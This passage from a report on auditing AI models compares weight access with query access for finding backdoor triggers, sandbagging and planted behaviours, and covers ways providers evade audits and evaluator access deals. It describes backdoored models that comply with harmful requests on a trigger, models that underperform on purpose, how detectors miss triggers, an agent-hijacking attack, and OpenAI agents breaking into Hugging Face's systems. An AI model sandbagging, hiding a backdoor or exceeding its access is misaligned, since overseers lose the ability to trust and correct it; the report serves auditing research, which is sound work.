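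An earlier draft of the paper made white-box methods look unrealistically good at finding the secret word. The training data consisted almost entirely of conversations about the secret, so the models developed activation patterns that pointed to it even when it was irrelevant. Cywiński and colleagues then added ten times as many unrelated examples, which removed much of this advantage. Other experiments with planted behaviours may have the same problem.

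The query methods that worked here did badly in the sandbagging contest. Taylor and colleagues had the sandbaggers write user messages too, but these messages were incriminating no more often than those from benign models. Cedar had learned to imitate a weaker model, and may have been unable to describe its sandbagging. Asking a model to complete a confession is most useful when the model can describe what it is hiding.

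### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

An auditor who has a model both before and after fine-tuning can subtract the old weights from the new ones. Suppose a layer turns two numbers (a₁, a₂) into two others, and fine-tuning changes its weight matrix W as follows:

W_before = [1 0; 0 1],  W_after = [1 3; 0 1],  ΔW = [0 3; 0 0]

The semicolon separates the rows. The layer's output changes by (3a₂, 0), so the change points in the direction (1, 0) whatever the input. In a real model ΔW is large and messy, but a standard calculation called the singular value decomposition finds the directions in which ΔW changes the output most.

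Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use these directions to recognise backdoor triggers as they arrive. For each direction, their program records the highest and lowest alignment it has seen with the model's activations, and flags an input that falls outside this range. They monitor 40 directions per layer. Each direction has two records to break, and the n-th ordinary input in a random sequence breaks a given one with probability about 1/n. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm on that input is therefore at most about

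2t/n

For a model with 32 layers, t is 1,280, so this bound falls to 1% after 256,000 ordinary inputs. Zhong and Raghunathan confirmed in experiments that the false alarm rate falls as the program processes more inputs.

They tested nine kinds of backdoored model that complied with harmful requests when a trigger was present. For eight of them, the program flagged at least 93% of the triggered replies and raised false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary conversations. For the ninth, it flagged only 67% of the triggered replies, probably because the trigger included common words such as "OpenAI", which had already widened the normal range.

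For five of the models, they also compared their method with BEAT, a detector that uses only queries. The table gives the share of triggered prompts that each method caught.

| Model | Weight differences, under 2% false alarms | Queries, 2% false alarms | Queries, 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 1.9% | 63.6% |
| 2 | 100% | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| 3 | 100% | 32.0% | 97.8% |
| 4 | 100% | 2.9% | 26.8% |
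| 5 | 100% | 8.0% | 43.5% |

This is the largest advantage for weight access in any of these experiments, but Zhong and Raghunathan were comparing their own weight-based method with only one query method, BEAT. They used varied conversations that included jailbreak attempts, which are harder to tell from triggers, whereas BEAT's developers had tested it on 100 short prompts.

The advantage also applies more to monitoring than to an audit before release. The program can recognise a trigger when somebody sends it, but can't produce one. Zhong and Raghunathan state that when the method searches a collection of conversations for unknown behaviours, it can't find a backdoor whose trigger never appears there. No collection would contain the 128-bit string. If the original model already had the backdoor, subtracting its weights would remove the evidence.

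The same method found traces of unlearning, or training meant to make a model forget a topic. In three models, it flagged between 36% and 95% of replies to questions about the material they were meant to forget. Zhong and Raghunathan also restored about 77% of one model's original score on a biology test by altering activations along the directions the method had found. This is evidence that the model still had the knowledge.

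For ordinary commercial models, the researchers looked at the conversations that gave the most extreme values along each direction. Several directions in Qwen 2.5 concerned emojis, and in tests Qwen used emojis in half its replies, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama. Reading the training data can lead to different conclusions, because the content a model was trained on may have had little effect on it. Political content made up about 2% to 4% of the sampled fine-tuning examples for OLMo, but none of the directions the researchers labelled concerned politics.

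Query methods do better when the aim is to describe general changes in behaviour. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared a method based on sparse autoencoders with one in which a language model describes the differences between two models in words. The two performed about equally well, and the language model method usually found more abstract differences. However, the comparison measured how interesting and general the findings were, not whether a method found a planted trigger. An experiment by Minder and colleagues, cited by Sheshadri and colleagues, had the opposite result. An agent that compared activations before and after fine-tuning identified the subject of the training much more accurately than one that relied on prompts.

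### A small model that queries can cover

Queries can also be enough for much simpler models. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, trained eight models to predict stroke patients' outcomes from 25 facts about each patient. They created 24 flawed copies, for example by making a model underestimate the risk for one group or reverse the effect of a known risk factor. GPT-6 Astra, a large language model that could only request predictions, then audited each of the 32 models three times. Its instructions did not mention planted flaws.

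The auditor found the flaw in 69 of 72 audits. A program that Liu and Yang wrote knowing which kinds of flaw to expect found all 24 flaws. The auditor also raised many false or trivial alarms. Of its 1,089 reports that could be checked, 60% failed the check set in advance. Most of these described real but small irregularities, but 15% of the checkable reports described something that wasn't in the model at all.

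Liu and Yang gave the auditor weights for only two of the models, both without flaws. The auditor had to write a formula that reproduced each model's predictions. Its formulas accounted for 95.1% of the variation in those predictions when it had the weights and 94.7% when it didn't. Liu and Yang also cite their earlier study of simulated networks, in which a language model with a calculator described and audited the networks equally well with weights or queries.

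This fits the theory of how many queries an audit needs. The flawed models underestimated risk for groups that each made up 6% to 13% of patients. A random sample of 50 patients would include at least one member of even the smallest group about 95% of the time, and the auditor could request thousands of predictions. The experiment doesn't show whether weights would help with a flaw that affects one patient in a billion.

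### Fine-tuning, reading activations and following gradients

Fine-tuning to bring out suppressed abilities is the best-supported use of weight access. In the sandbagging contest, fine-tuning on one correct example restored Cedar's abilities after the same auditors had tried many prompts on the same model without success. Taylor and colleagues note that this agrees with earlier work on password-locked models. De facto white-box access is enough for this kind of fine-tuning.

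The method requires the auditor to know which ability to look for and to have a correct example of it. Examples from one test improved Cedar's scores on other tests but did not improve Oak's scores on its security puzzles. A model that sandbags to pursue its own goals might also perform well during training and go back to sandbagging on other tasks. Fine-tuning could teach the model with the 128-bit trigger to write a recipe that the auditor already had, but this would not reveal the trigger or show that one existed.

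Reading a model's internals has had mixed results. Probes pointed to Cedar when transcripts did not, and weight differences were far better than queries at recognising triggers. But white-box tools helped with only some models on AuditBench, and Cywiński and colleagues found that the best query methods outperformed white-box ones. The auditor often has to know what a suspicious pattern looks like. When Taylor and colleagues examined an ordinary Llama 3.3 with sparse autoencoders, its most active feature on the tests concerned refusing unethical requests, although the model hadn't refused anything. An auditor could easily have mistaken this for a sign of sandbagging.

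Contests between auditors provide the least evidence about gradients, because none of these experiments compared auditors who used gradients to search for inputs with auditors who had only queries. The first phase of the sandbagging contest prohibited gradients. There are good reasons to expect gradients to help, including the attacks that Casper and colleagues describe and Wu and Hilton's success in using gradients to estimate rare outputs of small models. But an attack that makes a model misbehave shows only that a bad input can be found, not how much sooner an auditor would find it with gradients or whether a good query method would have found it too.

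### From planted behaviours to real audits

In every experiment with hidden behaviours in language models, researchers planted the behaviours themselves, usually through brief fine-tuning. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such training changes a small and easily interpreted part of a model's activations, whereas a fault that developed gradually over months of training might leave more diffuse traces. White-box methods therefore probably perform better in these experiments than they would in practice.

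Other features of the experiments favour queries. Many of the behaviours on AuditBench, such as flattery, appear often in ordinary conversation, so an auditor can notice them without the weights. None of the comparisons required auditors to find a behaviour that occurs once in a billion prompts, which is the kind that queries have the most difficulty finding.

The auditors usually also knew there was something to find. The agent on AuditBench was told to identify a planted behaviour, and all 56 models had one, so its score included no penalty for false accusations. Taylor and colleagues included benign models, and the blue team initially accused all three. In a real audit the auditor may not know whether anything is wrong, so a tool that flags something suspicious in every model is of little use.

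The two sandbaggers and the 56 AuditBench models were all versions of Llama 3.3 70B, so the results may be specific to that model. The auditors ranged from Gemma 3 4B to teams of specialists, so comparisons between studies can't separate the effect of access from the effect of skill.

### What a fair test would hold constant

A fair test would randomly assign auditors to different kinds of access and give them the same models, time, computing limit and information about what to look for. Runs that tools make for the auditor should count towards the computing limit. Developers of query tools and white-box tools should have equal time to improve them on practice models, and the people who hide behaviours in the test models should be free to train those models against both kinds of tools. Some of the models should have no hidden behaviours, and auditors should lose points for reporting any in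 them.

To settle the question left open by Marks and colleagues, the test would need four groups:

| | No training data | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Group A | Group B |
| Weights | Group C | Group D |

Comparing A with C would show what the weights add when the auditor has no training data, and comparing B with D would show what they add when the auditor has it. The differences might not be equal, since the weights may add little if a search of the training data already finds most hidden behaviours.

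Each group would need about 95 independent audits to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the success rate from 40% to 60% at the usual 5% significance level. Automated agents make that many audits practical, but repeated audits of the same model don't give independent results. In Liu and Yang's experiment, the three audits of each flawed model either all found the flaw or all missed it, so the 72 audits provide only about as much information as 24. A test of weight access therefore needs many different hidden behaviours, from common to very rare, as well as many auditors.

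## What access auditors are given and how they know they tested the deployed model

Sampling tells an auditor about the deployed model only if the auditor's queries reach the model that users get. A company can answer auditors with a different model, or change some of the answers. In 2025, Reuters reported that Meta had tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators searched for in its public ad library while investigating scams, then run the same searches and deleted the scam ads they returned. This made the library look cleaner to the regulators than it was. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* cites this case and calculates how little a company has to change to pass a fairness audit.

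### How few answers a company has to change

Suppose an auditor sends n applications to a hiring tool and compares the shares of men and women it accepts. Let d be the true gap between these shares, ε the largest gap the rules allow, and n_min the number of applications from the smaller group. Changing one answer narrows the gap by at most 1/n_min, so the company has to change at least

m = (d − ε) · n_min

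answers, rounded up. With 200 men, 200 women and a gap that exceeds the limit by 0.01, it has to change only two.

The auditor can include some applications whose true answers they already know, perhaps because they submitted them earlier through an ordinary customer's account. If the company changes the answer to one of these "canaries", the auditor catches it. The probability of this is

P = 1 − (1 − q·m/n)ᵏ

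Here k is the number of canaries, and q is the probability that the company can't tell a canary from the other applications. With m = 2, n = 400, q = 0.8 and k = 5, P is about 2%. The auditor would need about 173 canaries for an even chance of catching the company, and would then already know almost half the answers.

The paper proposes keeping the company from learning which answers the auditor reads. The two sides agree on a set of candidates larger than the auditor's sample, say 2,000 applications. The company runs the tool on all of them and sends the auditor a cryptographic digest, which prevents it from changing the answers later. The auditor picks 400 candidates at random and fetches their answers by private information retrieval, a way of reading a database without its owner learning which entries were read. For each answer, the auditor sends an encrypted list with a 1 at the wanted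 position and 0 everywhere else. The company multiplies its table by this list, which it cannot decrypt, and the auditor decrypts the result. One retrieval took 28 milliseconds from a 128-megabyte table and under four seconds from an 8-gigabyte one.

The company can no longer change only the answers the auditor will read, but it knows the 2,000 candidates and can change answers throughout the set. Hiding the same excess of 0.01 takes ten changes in 2,000, the same proportion as two in 400, so canaries are no more likely to catch them. Any improvement comes from the company not knowing which 400 applications will be chosen. Those 400 may show a larger gap than the full set, so a company that wants to be 95% sure of passing has to leave a safety margin. The paper's theorem proves that a margin of about 0.21 is enough for 200 men and 200 women, but not that it is necessary. A standard normal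 approximation gives at most about 0.08, so the company could pass with far fewer changes than the paper suggests.

In experiments on credit, reoffending and hate-speech data, the protocol roughly doubled the chance of detection in most cases. With 50 canaries, the chance of catching a company that hid a racial gap in the reoffending data rose from 68% to 90%. However, the theorem's margin was larger than the permitted gap in all seven comparisons, so no number of changes could meet its target. The doubling occurred because the paper assumed that the company would then remove the whole gap, whereas in the ordinary audit it had to remove only half.

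The protocol also assumes that a regulator can force the company to take part and that the candidates resemble real applicants. It guarantees that the answers stay fixed, but not that they come from the tool the company uses. A company could fill the table with answers from a fairer model that it doesn't use on real applicants, and only the canaries could expose this.

### Testing which model is answering

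Customers who buy access to a language model through a reseller have a similar problem, because the reseller can save money by substituting a cheaper model. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats this as a problem of testing whether two samples of replies come from the same distribution. Suppose the genuine model answers "yes" to some prompt half the time and the cheaper model 30% of the time. With about 90 replies from each, an auditor has an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the reseller sends only one request in ten to the cheaper model, "yes" becomes 48% of its replies, and the auditor needs about 9,800 replies from each source.

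*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test that is harder for a dishonest provider to recognise. The auditor sends ordinary-looking prompts, each only once, and checks where the replies rank among replies from the genuine model. If the provider serves that model, every rank is equally likely. The paper cites earlier work in which providers evaded detection by substituting the model at random or by behaving honestly on benchmark questions.

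Honest providers run the same model with different settings and software, so a test for exact equality may wrongly flag them. *API-TAIL* (2026) adjusts for such differences by fitting a temperature, the setting that controls how random the replies are, and then counts the replies that are still very improbable for the claimed model. A different model can produce noticeably more of these even when the average reply hardly changes. The test detected a 10% substitution with a few hundred requests, which cost cents, and a few minutes on a graphics processor. It met its false-alarm standard on all 26 honest services tested. The auditor scores the replies on their own computer, so the method best suits models with published weights.

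*KBF* (2026) uses differences in models' knowledge to compare a reseller's service with the developer's official one, without needing the weights. It detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved a reseller money and raised no false alarms in 16 checks of genuine services. With so few checks, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 17%.

When the developer is under suspicion, an auditor can't use the official service as the standard of comparison, but can compare replies from the audit interface with replies bought anonymously through an ordinary account. This requires no cooperation, but it reveals only differences that show up on the prompts tried. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found that one unofficial reseller's "GPT-5" differed statistically from the official model on mathematics and science questions, but warns that passing such a test doesn't certify that a provider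 is honest. The test would also fail to distinguish a clean model from its copy with the 128-bit trigger.

### Proving that a file is in use

Access to the weights doesn't solve this problem. An auditor can study a file for months without learning whether the developer's servers run it.

The developer could publish a hash of the weights file when the audit begins. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so the developer couldn't later claim that the auditor had examined a different file. This takes little effort, but it doesn't show which model the servers run. The hash also changes if the developer reorders the neurons or rounds the weights to save memory, so the auditor has to approve a new hash for every version in use, even when the changes are harmless.

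An attested machine provides stronger evidence that auditors tested the deployed model. It contains a secure processor that hashes the software and weights loaded into the machine and signs the result with a key that the machine's owner can't extract. A user's device can check the signature before sending a prompt. According to the manipulation paper, secure hardware requires trust in its manufacturer and restricts how companies can deploy a model. Attestation also has to cover the system instructions and filters, since changing either can change the replies. If users' devices don't check the signature, the developer can keep one attested machine for auditors and send everyone else's requests to other machines.

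With a zero-knowledge proof, users don't have to trust the hardware. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights, which fixes them without revealing them. It can then attach a proof to any reply showing that the committed weights produced it. The random numbers used to sample the reply have to be fixed too, or the developer could pick whichever sampled reply it preferred. These proofs can require a lot of computation, and the developer has to cooperate in producing them.

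The developer wouldn't need to prove every reply. Suppose it signs all its replies, and an auditor later selects 30 at random and demands proofs. A developer that had used another model for 10% of requests would go undetected with probability 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. The developer would have to keep the prompts and random numbers until the audit, which creates a privacy risk.

These methods establish only which model produced a reply. They don't show that the committed model is safe, because a backdoored model would pass the same checks as a clean one.

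### What evaluators have received

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission, or independent experts it appoints, evaluate general-purpose models when a company's documents are not enough to judge compliance or when the Commission is investigating systemic risks. The Commission can request access through an interface or other technical means, including source code. This wording seems broad enough to cover weights, though it doesn't mention them. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The code of practice doesn't define "appropriate" access, and most known access by outside evaluators has come from voluntary agreements.

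In 2023 the Alignment Research Center's evaluation team, now an independent nonprofit called METR, tested early versions of GPT-4. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes the team's view that it would have to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before it could reliably judge the launched model's risky abilities.

Evaluators have since had more access to final versions. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside assessors of its o3 model received early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had access through an interface to the final checkpoint and to a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. It could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning text the model writes before its answer. METR had more access than an ordinary customer, but it was still sending prompts and reading text. It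 worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report.

Auditors can also be sure they are testing what users get by testing the released product. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which helped its experts understand how the system worked. They later attacked the released version and found two security flaws that they at first thought were useless to attackers. They then combined these flaws with a technique for hijacking the AI agent, and the resulting attack worked about half the time.

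Some evaluators have also received internal documents. For a review in 2025, METR saw Anthropic's unredacted report on the risk that its models would sabotage the company's work, saw a draft of the company's internal review, received written answers to its questions and interviewed key employees. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. They let METR test internal models, read their chains of thought and review non-public evidence. The companies could decide which of that evidence METR published, but had no editorial control over the report.

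The documents and interviews are outside-the-box access, which can show, for example, whether a developer looked into a warning sign during training. But evaluators can't easily check whether the developer has shown them everything relevant.

METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists three evaluations done without company involvement, all of models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that publish weights. An auditor with published weights can start without permission and choose any test, but doesn't get access to internal records or staff.

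### Employee-level access

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match this. Later that month both companies signed a voluntary White House accord, agreeing to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that evaluators have no uniform rules to follow.

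Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had given six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems similar to what its own risk assessment teams have, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that the access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

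Without the architecture, this isn't full white-box access as Casper and colleagues define it, because nobody can run or interpret weights without knowing which operations use them. The six evaluators may still learn more about Anthropic's conduct from internal systems than they would from the weights, since those systems can show what the company knew and when.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less access. Reuters describes three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in this tier, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. METR is in the highest tier. Anthropic also named Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as an evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic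 have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on November 16. In ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company says that assessors receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", such as checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems. The details differ between the four:

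| Assessor | Subject | Access agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and researchers, for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, the tests, their results and safety documents, for six weeks |
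| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Model internals, through Goodfire's own analysis software |

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but says they fall well short of Altman's pledge. The assessors can't read the company's Slack messages and can speak only to certain employees, and none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed made similar criticisms. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can often approve the individual members of the assessors' teams. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but OpenAI itself acknowledges that METR's assessment is narrower than METR proposed.

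Goodfire's access comes closest to what Casper and colleagues asked for, but its findings will mainly go to OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve their models. This resembles the mixture of auditing and repair that O'Neil warned about. Goodfire will publish some findings, but its work is closer to consulting than to auditing.

OpenAI says the first assessments focus on models during training and internal use, so they don't establish which model the public receives. An evaluator with access to the production servers could easily check whether it is the tested model by comparing the hash of the tested checkpoint with that of the file in use. They would need a complete list of servers and would have to repeat the comparison at unannounced times.

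### Matching access to the question

Auditors can often answer a question without a copy of the weights if the developer gives them the right kind of limited access.

| Access | A question it helps to answer | Main risk to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities | How likely is a harmful reply that never appeared in the sample? | The probabilities make it easier to copy the model's behaviour |
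| Fine-tuning interface | Does the model have an ability that it conceals? | Someone could obtain a version without safeguards |
| Activations on request | Does the model process a suspicious input unusually? | Large exports reveal how the model works |
| Work on the developer's premises | How did the developer train the model, and which version is in use? | Evaluators see trade secrets and private conversations |

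Auditors can make forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues with only output probabilities, and can run tests like the one on the sandbagging model Cedar with only a fine-tuning interface. The developer can limit the risk of fine-tuning by keeping the altered model on its own servers and deleting it afterwards.

Activations can take up more space than the model's weights. A layer with 5,000 activations of 16 bits each produces 10 kilobytes per token, so 10,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens produce 100 gigabytes. The weights of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 take up 64 gigabytes at the same precision. A developer that limits outgoing data to protect its weights therefore can't let auditors export activations freely. It could instead run the auditor's classifier on its own servers and release one score per conversation, about 20 kilobytes in total.

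Even careful evaluators can suffer security breaches. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive. A developer can't recall stolen weights the way it can cancel a stolen key, so every evaluator with its own copy adds a risk that lasts as long as the model is worth stealing. De facto white-box access avoids this risk, but an auditor who suspects that the developer would falsify the results needs either their own copy of the weights or one of the proofs described above.

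On-site access carries less risk of theft but takes more of the evaluators' time. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers investigated. According to Mother Jones, they had six days on site and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers. Apollo's team of six will have four months, or 24 person-months, to assess four claims about OpenAI's models, compared with 18 person-days on site for the Hugging Face investigation. For questions about a developer's conduct, more time with the records may help an auditor more than access to the weights.
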